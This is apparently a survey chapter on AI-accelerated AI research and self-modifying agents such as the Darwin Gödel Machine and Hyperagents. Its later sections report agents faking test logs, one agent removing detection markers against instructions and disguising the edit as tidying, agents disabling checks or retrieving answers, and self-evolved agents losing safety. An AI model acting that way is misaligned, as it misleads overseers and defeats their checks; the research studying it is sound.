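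The best public evidence on capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing researchers. They tracked an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4.

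METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

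In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This is close to 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or 1.74.

| Measure at Anthropic | Increase | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2024 |
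| Research staff's estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4× | working without AI |
| Staff's estimate in informal polls, October 2026 | 12× | working without AI |
| Rate of capability growth, October 2026 | about 2× | March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Part of that increase due to AI | 1.7× | the earlier rate |

### How a tenfold speed-up can double progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to explain how the larger and smaller figures can both be roughly right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

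In the model, capability depends on training compute (the computation used to train an AI system) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If compute growth stays at one unit, algorithmic progress must rise to three units to double the total to four.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, then

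speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computers, tripling the speed of progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the rest take more work. This is close to the 12-fold average from the polls, but the polls are too informal to confirm it.

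### The case for further acceleration

Cotra argues that the effect could compound quickly, because better models speed up the researchers who make the next ones. Anthropic adds that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, rather than from rare breakthroughs. Claude is good at this iterative work. Even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, people who spend their time setting directions can each oversee far more work than before.

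Claude may also be getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The first test therefore shows that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

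In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the strong model achieves with weak supervision and what it achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

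Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Lifland and colleagues expect an earlier milestone, AI systems so capable at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. After the METR assessment, all of the forecasters said this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 at under 4%.

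### Limits from compute and research judgement

In Cotra's model, limited compute could also hold the loop back. If labour becomes 100 times as productive but experiment compute stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes only ten times as fast, and each further doubling of speed takes four times as much labour. Because discoveries also get harder, AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. As in Burtsev's model, progress accelerates only if that help grows faster than the difficulty.

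Amdahl's law applies to organizations too. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, the whole job would be only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck, and acknowledges that supplies of chips and electricity could slow progress. It considers a stall unlikely because none of its measurements has levelled off so far.

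Compute has not prevented the recent acceleration, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but also points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, the evidence most worth checking.

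Research judgement is a more immediate limit. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs that this might change soon. Part of the difficulty is checking whether a result is right, which better evaluators can help with. Chen and colleagues treat choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate, earlier problem, which a better evaluator does not solve.

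METR's estimate compares one period with an earlier one, so it cannot show whether the rate will keep rising. If progress doubled its pace once and then held steady, it could still lead to very capable systems soon, though it would not be runaway improvement. In one of their simplest forecasts, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent trend in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still predict that AI will probably be able to replace human AI researchers by the end of 2027.

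## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve rewrote matrix routines and scheduling rules, but people wrote AlphaEvolve itself. Other researchers have built agents that edit their own code. These edits take effect as soon as the new version starts, unlike a faster training routine.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built an early system of this kind, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in 2023. It starts with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds, partly by adopting standard search methods such as genetic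 algorithms, but with the weaker GPT-3.5, its average performance fell.

Zhang and colleagues saw another weakness in earlier systems, which was that the skills needed to solve the test problems are not always the skills an agent needs to change itself. They therefore built the Darwin Gödel Machine around coding, where the two sets of skills largely overlap. An agent that gets better at editing other people's software should also get better at editing its own.

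### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent built on a frozen model. The agent has one tool that runs commands and another that views files or overwrites them whole. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's test attempts and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.

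The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and usually on 50 more if it still works. It discards any agent that can no longer edit code, because that agent cannot modify itself. It adds every other agent to the archive, even if the agent scores lower than its parent.

The choice of parent balances performance against novelty. If an agent solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working offspring, its chance of selection is proportional to

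w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working offspring has a weight of 0.5/10, or 0.05. An agent that solves only 20% and has no working offspring has a weight of 0.047. The system is therefore almost as likely to build on the weaker agent as on the stronger one.

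### Gains on two coding benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes pass hidden tests. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages, and most of the exercises need changes to only one file.

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced scored 51.0% on the same tasks. On Polyglot, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%, on the full benchmark.

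Most of the changes were ordinary software improvements. Some let the agents view selected lines of a file and replace a piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file. Others had them try a task several times, take earlier attempts into account and ask another model to pick the best result. Another made the agent try again if its solution was empty or altered only test files. Some of the gain came from doing more work on each task. The better agents cost more to run than the first one, but more expensive agents did not always score higher.

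### What the archive and self-modification contributed

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made every change, so the editing agent never improved. The second had no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

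| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The search made almost no progress without an archive, because one bad edit weakened every later version. The archive also let the search pass through temporary setbacks. The best SWE-bench agent has two ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. Lenski and colleagues found the same pattern in Avida, where a harmful mutation came just before the hardest function evolved.

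Self-modification in the strict sense contributed less. When the original agent made every change, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. Letting improved agents make the changes added the rest. More direct evidence that improved agents edited better is that 51.3% of new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the changes.

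A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, so the comparison did not hold spending equal. More money might not have closed the gap, since progress under the original agent had already slowed. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but their SWE-bench result comes from a single run.

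### Do the improvements carry over to other models?

The gains on SWE-bench carried over to other models, so the system had not merely adapted its scaffold to the habits of one model. The scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. With the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its improvement came from the evolved scaffold.

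Polyglot gave the opposite result. The scaffold evolved there with o3-mini solving the tasks, and it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three more tasks out of 225 in each case. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalize, but gains this small could be due to chance. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original agent, with no evolution, raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 iterations of self-modification produced.

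Some improvements also carried over between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%.

### The Huxley and Mendel Gödel Machines

Later systems kept the archive but changed how the search uses it. A high-scoring agent may produce poor descendants, for example because its code is so tangled that further edits break it. The Huxley Gödel Machine therefore adds up the tasks solved and failed by an agent and all its descendants, and uses the totals to estimate how promising that family is.

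Suppose agent A solved 30 of its 50 tasks, but its descendants solved 20 of 100. Agent B solved 25 of 50, and its descendants solved 70 of 100. A has the better score, but B's family solved 95 of 150 tasks and A's solved 50 of 150, so the system will usually build on B. It draws a random number for each family from a probability distribution based on these totals, then builds on the agent whose family gets the highest number. Families with few results have wide distributions, so they still get picked sometimes. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes a theorem behind this approach. Under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of how productive each family will be is enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this from a limited number of tests.

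The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Huxley's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence behind each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent a record of one failed task. Mendel can also show it records of two tasks it attempted, so it can look for a shared cause. For a third kind of edit, Mendel shows it how an agent from another branch handled the same task. The agent then tries to work out what the other did better and build that into its own code, without copying the other's code.

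Comparison should help because it narrows the search for a fault. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. A random guess finds the fault one time in ten. If the same fault made a second task fail, and the two tasks share three parts, a guess among those three finds it one time in three. Liu and colleagues simulated searches based on this idea, and Mendel's advantage disappeared when they assumed that comparisons did not improve the chance of a successful fix.

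They then ran Huxley and Mendel from the same starting agents, with the same model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) and the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after evolving with Qwen | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

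On SWE-bench, Mendel leads Huxley by three tasks, a difference too small to establish with so few tasks and runs. The lead on Polyglot is larger. Removing the comparison between tasks cut Mendel's Polyglot score to 79.7%, and removing the comparison between branches cut it to 74.6%. Mendel also comes out ahead in the third row of the table, because Huxley's improvements on Polyglot did not help at all on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

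According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent changes its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task, rather than in separate rounds of evolution.

### Hyperagents: editing the procedure that makes the edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that reads the logs and proposes an improvement, and the agents could not change it. The design also works only when the tests involve coding, because getting better at a task like judging research papers does not make an agent better at editing its own code.

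Jenny Zhang, who also co-led the earlier project, and her colleagues tried to remove both limits in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They combined two agents in one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The first task agent makes a single call to a language model. The first meta agent receives little more than the results of earlier tests, the number of iterations left and an instruction to modify any part of the code. An archive like that of the Darwin Gödel Machine stores the versions.

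The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median with a 95% confidence interval from repeatedly resampling the five results. With so few runs, the interval stretches from the worst run to the best. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 (interval 0.231 to 0.280), a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, although the meta agent's instructions were not designed for coding.

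They then spent 100 iterations evolving agents for two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The practice task was to make the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

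| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
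| Existing solution written by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review exaggerates the gain in judgement. The starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. The task has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. In one run, an agent that had learned the format but accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. Most of the improvement in judgement is therefore the rise from roughly 0.5 to 0.71.

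Hyperagents clearly beat the unadapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks. They did not differ statistically significantly from the version adapted by hand, but they reached that level without manual adaptation. In the robot test, Hyperagents almost always found scoring functions that made the robot jump, while the version adapted by hand often got no further than functions that made it stand tall.

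The meta agents also built tools for themselves. They added a record of scores across generations and a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that the latest paper reviewer accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time, attributed this to an over-correction in the previous version, and set a target for the next one. Other meta agents wrote checks that gave a warning when nearly all of an agent's answers were the same.

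### Measuring the ability to improve

A better task score doesn't prove that an agent has become better at making improvements. To test this separately, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. They take a meta agent M and a task agent A, freeze M, and let it produce k new task agents, starting from A and building on the results. Then

imp@k = (score of the best new agent) − (score of A)

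The best agent is chosen on one set of tasks and scored on another, so a lucky result during the search does not inflate its score. Because the meta agent M cannot change, any difference between two meta agents under the same conditions reflects how good they already are at improving other agents.

For the main experiment, the researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and gave them a task they had never seen, which was to grade solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems on a four-grade scale. They chose one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, favouring those whose descendants had improved most within a few generations, and gave each one 50 attempts.

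The transferred hyperagents scored zero on the new task at first, but after 50 attempts the best graders they produced had a median score of 0.630. The original meta agent had a median of 0.0. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, tested the same way, also had a median of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.010), although they had improved greatly on their original tasks.

A transferred hyperagent includes both a task agent and a meta agent, so the researchers also transferred each part separately.

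| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. Its worst run reached 0.55, while the original meta agent's best reached 0.13. This is strong evidence that the process produced a better improver, and that the improvement carried over to tasks it had not evolved on.

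The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the output format matters here too. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An agent that gets none of its first 10 tasks right also receives zero for all the others, so the original meta agent had almost no feedback to guide it. Part of the 0.63 may therefore reflect an ability to notice and fix a formatting fault, which is a useful general skill but one that an improver needs to learn only once.

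A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from a grader that already worked. ProofAutoGrader, which other researchers had written, scored 0.670 on the test tasks. A transferred meta agent that could keep changing itself raised the score to 0.700 after 200 iterations. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The process can thus improve a good human-written solution, but much less than it improves a broken one.

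### Does a better improver build a still better one?

Runaway improvement would require each improved meta agent to produce an even better one. One could test this by measuring imp@k for a series of meta agents, each built by the one before. The transfer experiment compares only the original meta agents with evolved ones, so it can't show whether the gains would grow or fade over such a series.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran Hyperagents on the grading task for 200 iterations and let the meta agent keep changing. Runs that started with transferred hyperagents, which were already better at making improvements, progressed faster, but most of their advantage had gone by the end. They reached 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that started from scratch, and the difference was not statistically significant.

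If each improvement made the next one larger, a head start should have widened the gap. The researchers point out that gains become harder at higher scores, which would narrow the gap even if the transferred improver remained better. But the transferred meta agents reached 0.630 in 50 iterations while frozen, and only 0.640 when they had four times as many iterations and could keep improving themselves.

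Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", but they consider them consistent with improvements that accumulate from one run to the next. The experiments support this in a limited sense, since useful tools and habits carry over to new tasks.

### The shape of the progress curves

The main curve for the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the best score so far at each iteration. This curve can never fall, even if the typical agent gets worse. It also rises by luck, even when the agents aren't improving. Suppose 80 equally good agents each attempt 50 tasks, with a 30% chance of solving each one. Their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. On average, the best score so far would be 30% after the first agent, about 40% after ten and about 46% after all 80.

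Real scores vary less than this, because agents reliably solve some tasks and reliably fail others. The system also retested its strongest SWE-bench agents on 140 more tasks. But luck in selection probably explains some of the drop from 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Results on tasks not used in the search are therefore better evidence than the curves.

Zhang and colleagues left open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving in a longer run. For Hyperagents, they report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible, and that new tasks might sustain progress. A frozen model could also limit progress, because a scaffold can help a model use its abilities but does not add to what it has learned. Mendel already scores 93.2% on Polyglot, close to the benchmark's ceiling.

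A steady rise over iterations can also hide falling returns per dollar spent on computing, because later agents may make more model calls in each iteration. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations of Hyperagents on paper review and robot design used about 84 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but they did not compare methods at equal cost.

### How strong the model must be

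To prepare for a security experiment in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran three self-modifying systems with different models. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which always builds on the best version so far.

| Model | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | failed | not reported | not reported |
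| gpt-oss-120b | worked | failed | failed |
| Qwen3.5-397B | worked | worked | failed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not reported | not reported | failed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | worked | worked | worked |

All the models except Claude are open-weight. The three that Roesner and Kohno tried with Hyperagents produced only empty or broken changes. These were preliminary runs, and the researchers do not report how many attempts they made, so a different setup might have succeeded.

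The pattern suggests that a system needs a stronger model when people build less guidance into it. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its model detailed instructions for proposing a change and lists mistakes to avoid. Roesner and Kohno think the lack of such guidance explains why gpt-oss-120b failed with the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Hyperagents start with even less guidance. They are free to redesign their own method of improvement, but that freedom also leaves a weaker model with nothing to rely on at the start.

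The outcome depends on the system's design as well as the model's size. Liu and colleagues obtained their large gains with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B, but they used the more structured Huxley and Mendel systems. These results and GPT-3.5's failure in the Self-Taught Optimizer suggest that there is a threshold of model capability, which varies with the design. Below it, edits do more harm than good, and further iterations don't help.

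### What stayed fixed

The agents in all these systems could edit prompts, tools, memory and controlling code, but not the model's weights. In Hyperagents, people also fixed the tasks, the evaluator and the number of iterations, and in the main experiments they fixed the rule for choosing parents. Hyperagents are only partly open-ended in Chen and colleagues' sense, because the meta agent can rewrite the improvement process, including itself, but not the evaluator used to judge which versions are better.

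In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run, the agents soon arrived at versions of a known method that gives extra weight to options that have been tried only a few times. The agents' rules led to an average score of 0.491 (0.387 to 0.512) across paper review and robot design, compared with 0.428 (0.407 to 0.432) for random choice and 0.532 (0.384 to 0.586) for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

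The researchers didn't let the agents change the evaluator, partly because an agent that can edit its own test can raise its score without improving. A fixed evaluator reduces this risk but does not remove it. In a side experiment, some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine faked test logs or disabled checks. Roesner and Kohno also found that the reference solutions to Polyglot-style tasks remained in the version history of the files given to the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes retrieved them, though the older models behind the published Polyglot scores may not have.

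## Evolved programs that game their tests or become less safe

Agents that cannot edit their evaluator can still evolve to score well without doing what its designer wanted. This happened in Avida years before language models wrote any of the changes. Charles Ofria was studying how Avida programs cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to exclude the extra speed that programs earn by performing logic tasks. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent.

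Copying rates stayed level at first, then rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. In the main population, these programs copied faster than their parents. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this case in a collection of such stories from the researchers involved.

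Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main population. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it passes, it can use the extra speed afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

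Mutation produced many programs that copied themselves quickly, and Ofria's test deleted those whose speed it could measure. The rest survived and multiplied, and they did not need to understand that Ofria was testing them.

### Why selection finds loopholes

Selection favors programs that score well on the tests, and exploiting a loophole often takes fewer changes than solving the problem. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one case, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another case, a candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, after which every candidate got a perfect score.

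A long search is likely to find even rare loopholes. If one edit in 100 exploits a fault in the scoring, a search of 150 edits has a 78% chance of including at least one such edit. That version is then more likely to be selected as a parent. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers usually had to correct the scoring several times before they got what they wanted.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine's faked test log

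The agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes reported results for tests they had never run. Zhang and colleagues found that when the input to Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one log, it listed six tests as passed and gave a running time. The false log became part of the agent's input, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed the tests.

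Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes this as the system hacking its reward function, while the research paper calls it hallucination. The paper's term fits better because the benchmark runs its own hidden tests, so a false log earns no points, and because the paper attributes the behaviour to the frozen model rather than to changes the agents made to themselves.

Score gaming did appear when Zhang and colleagues asked the system to eliminate these false reports in a follow-up experiment. They ran it for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three coding tasks. The agents' code added markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool, so markers in the model's ordinary text meant that it had imitated a tool call. An agent scored up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

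One agent, number 96, reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by removing false tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it still had the original problem. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker could not detect the problem. A comment in the new code made the change sound like routine tidying, describing it as "Use structured format instead of text markers".

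The researchers caught this because the archive records every change from parent to offspring, so they could see which lines had disappeared. According to Sakana AI, this happened in some other cases too. Someone still has to read the record and recognize the problem, however. The researchers had also hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that gaming was more common when the code was visible.

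### Four ways an agent can become less safe

An agent can also become less safe while getting better at its work without gaming its tests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied this in agents that changed in one of four ways: retraining the model, saving memories, making tools, or rearranging the workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

| Route | Measure | Before | After |
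|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unsafe tasks completed by a computer-use agent | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Tools | Unsafe behaviour when reusing a tool | not measured | 65.5% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% |

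The computer-use agent in the first row, SEAgent, trains itself on tasks based on its recent failures. It originally refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but stopped doing both after training. Its figures come from *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026). Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on coding problems they set for themselves, and all of them became less safe. Safety declined gradually in two such models that the researchers followed over 200 training steps.

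In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a software benchmark three times, saving strategies as it went, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Refusals fell by 45 percentage points, but successful harmful answers rose by only 20 points, so many of the requests it no longer refused still produced nothing harmful.

An agent with memory can also learn to pursue good ratings at someone's expense. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply. In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 cases with misleading histories of this kind. Leading models chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. The test did not measure how often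 such memories would arise in normal use.

In the tool experiment, each of eight models received 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first built a tool to unpack an ordinary archive file, then received an archive that might contain a dangerous file path. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent used it carelessly. The experiment has no earlier score for comparison, so this figure does not measure a decline in safety.

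The loss of safety is easiest to explain in the workflow experiment. A search program spent 20 iterations arranging calls to a model to solve more coding problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected one. The selection step improved ordinary code by favoring answers that worked, and on harmful requests the same preference tended to make it choose a detailed, working answer over a harmless imitation.

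### Harmless experience and lost restraint

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that seven models became less safe after saving memories only of harmless tasks. The agents practised web or household tasks, then received harmful requests. Every model carried out more of these requests than it had before saving the memories, on all three benchmarks.

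To test whether a longer prompt alone makes a model less cautious, the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On one web benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests at first, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22% with memories and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories therefore mattered. They mostly described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to stop.

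An agent can begin taking harmful actions without becoming less restrained. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these changes, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memories helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously blocked these actions.

In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining and did not recover on its own. When agents also remembered refusing harmful requests, they lost less safety but refused more harmless requests.

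### What SEABench measures

An agent that refuses harmful requests can still cause harm during an ordinary task by applying a habit in the wrong place. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional user. In each of its 48 sequences, the agent does five tasks during which it may change its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, then takes five safety tests during which it may not. A copy that never updates itself takes the same tests.

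Across three models, the evolved agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unevolved agents. But the evolved agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the unevolved ones failed none. Some updates turned a shortcut for one task into a general rule. One agent built a tool that removed private details only when asked.

The unevolved agent failed none of the tests because of how Das and colleagues chose them. They began with tests that agent had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for versions that only the evolved agent failed. The benchmark therefore shows that such failures exist and is useful for studying them, but 43.9% is not an estimate of how often they occur.

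The full set of tests tried during the search gives a fairer comparison. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and unevolved agents failed 833 (24.3%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases and only the unevolved one in 242, so adaptation sometimes coincided with safer behaviour. The eight-point gap may still overstate the difference, because the search was designed to find failures in the evolved agents.

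A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It worked less well when the fault was in a tool, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool's code caused the harm.

### When flaws persist and when they can be corrected

An unsafe update does not always cause harm later. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks, let them save skills, then cleared everything except the skills and started a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, but six caused no harm in the new session. An unsafe skill causes harm only if the agent finds it again and follows it.

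Mao and colleagues then checked skills both when an agent saved them and when it tried to reuse them. In tests on one agent, this cut the rate of harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the checks also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A version that protected useful steps reduced harm slightly less and kept the completion rate within 1.3 points of the rate without checks. In September 2026, Roesner and Kohno found that an agent's descendants can inherit flaws that someone plants in its tests.

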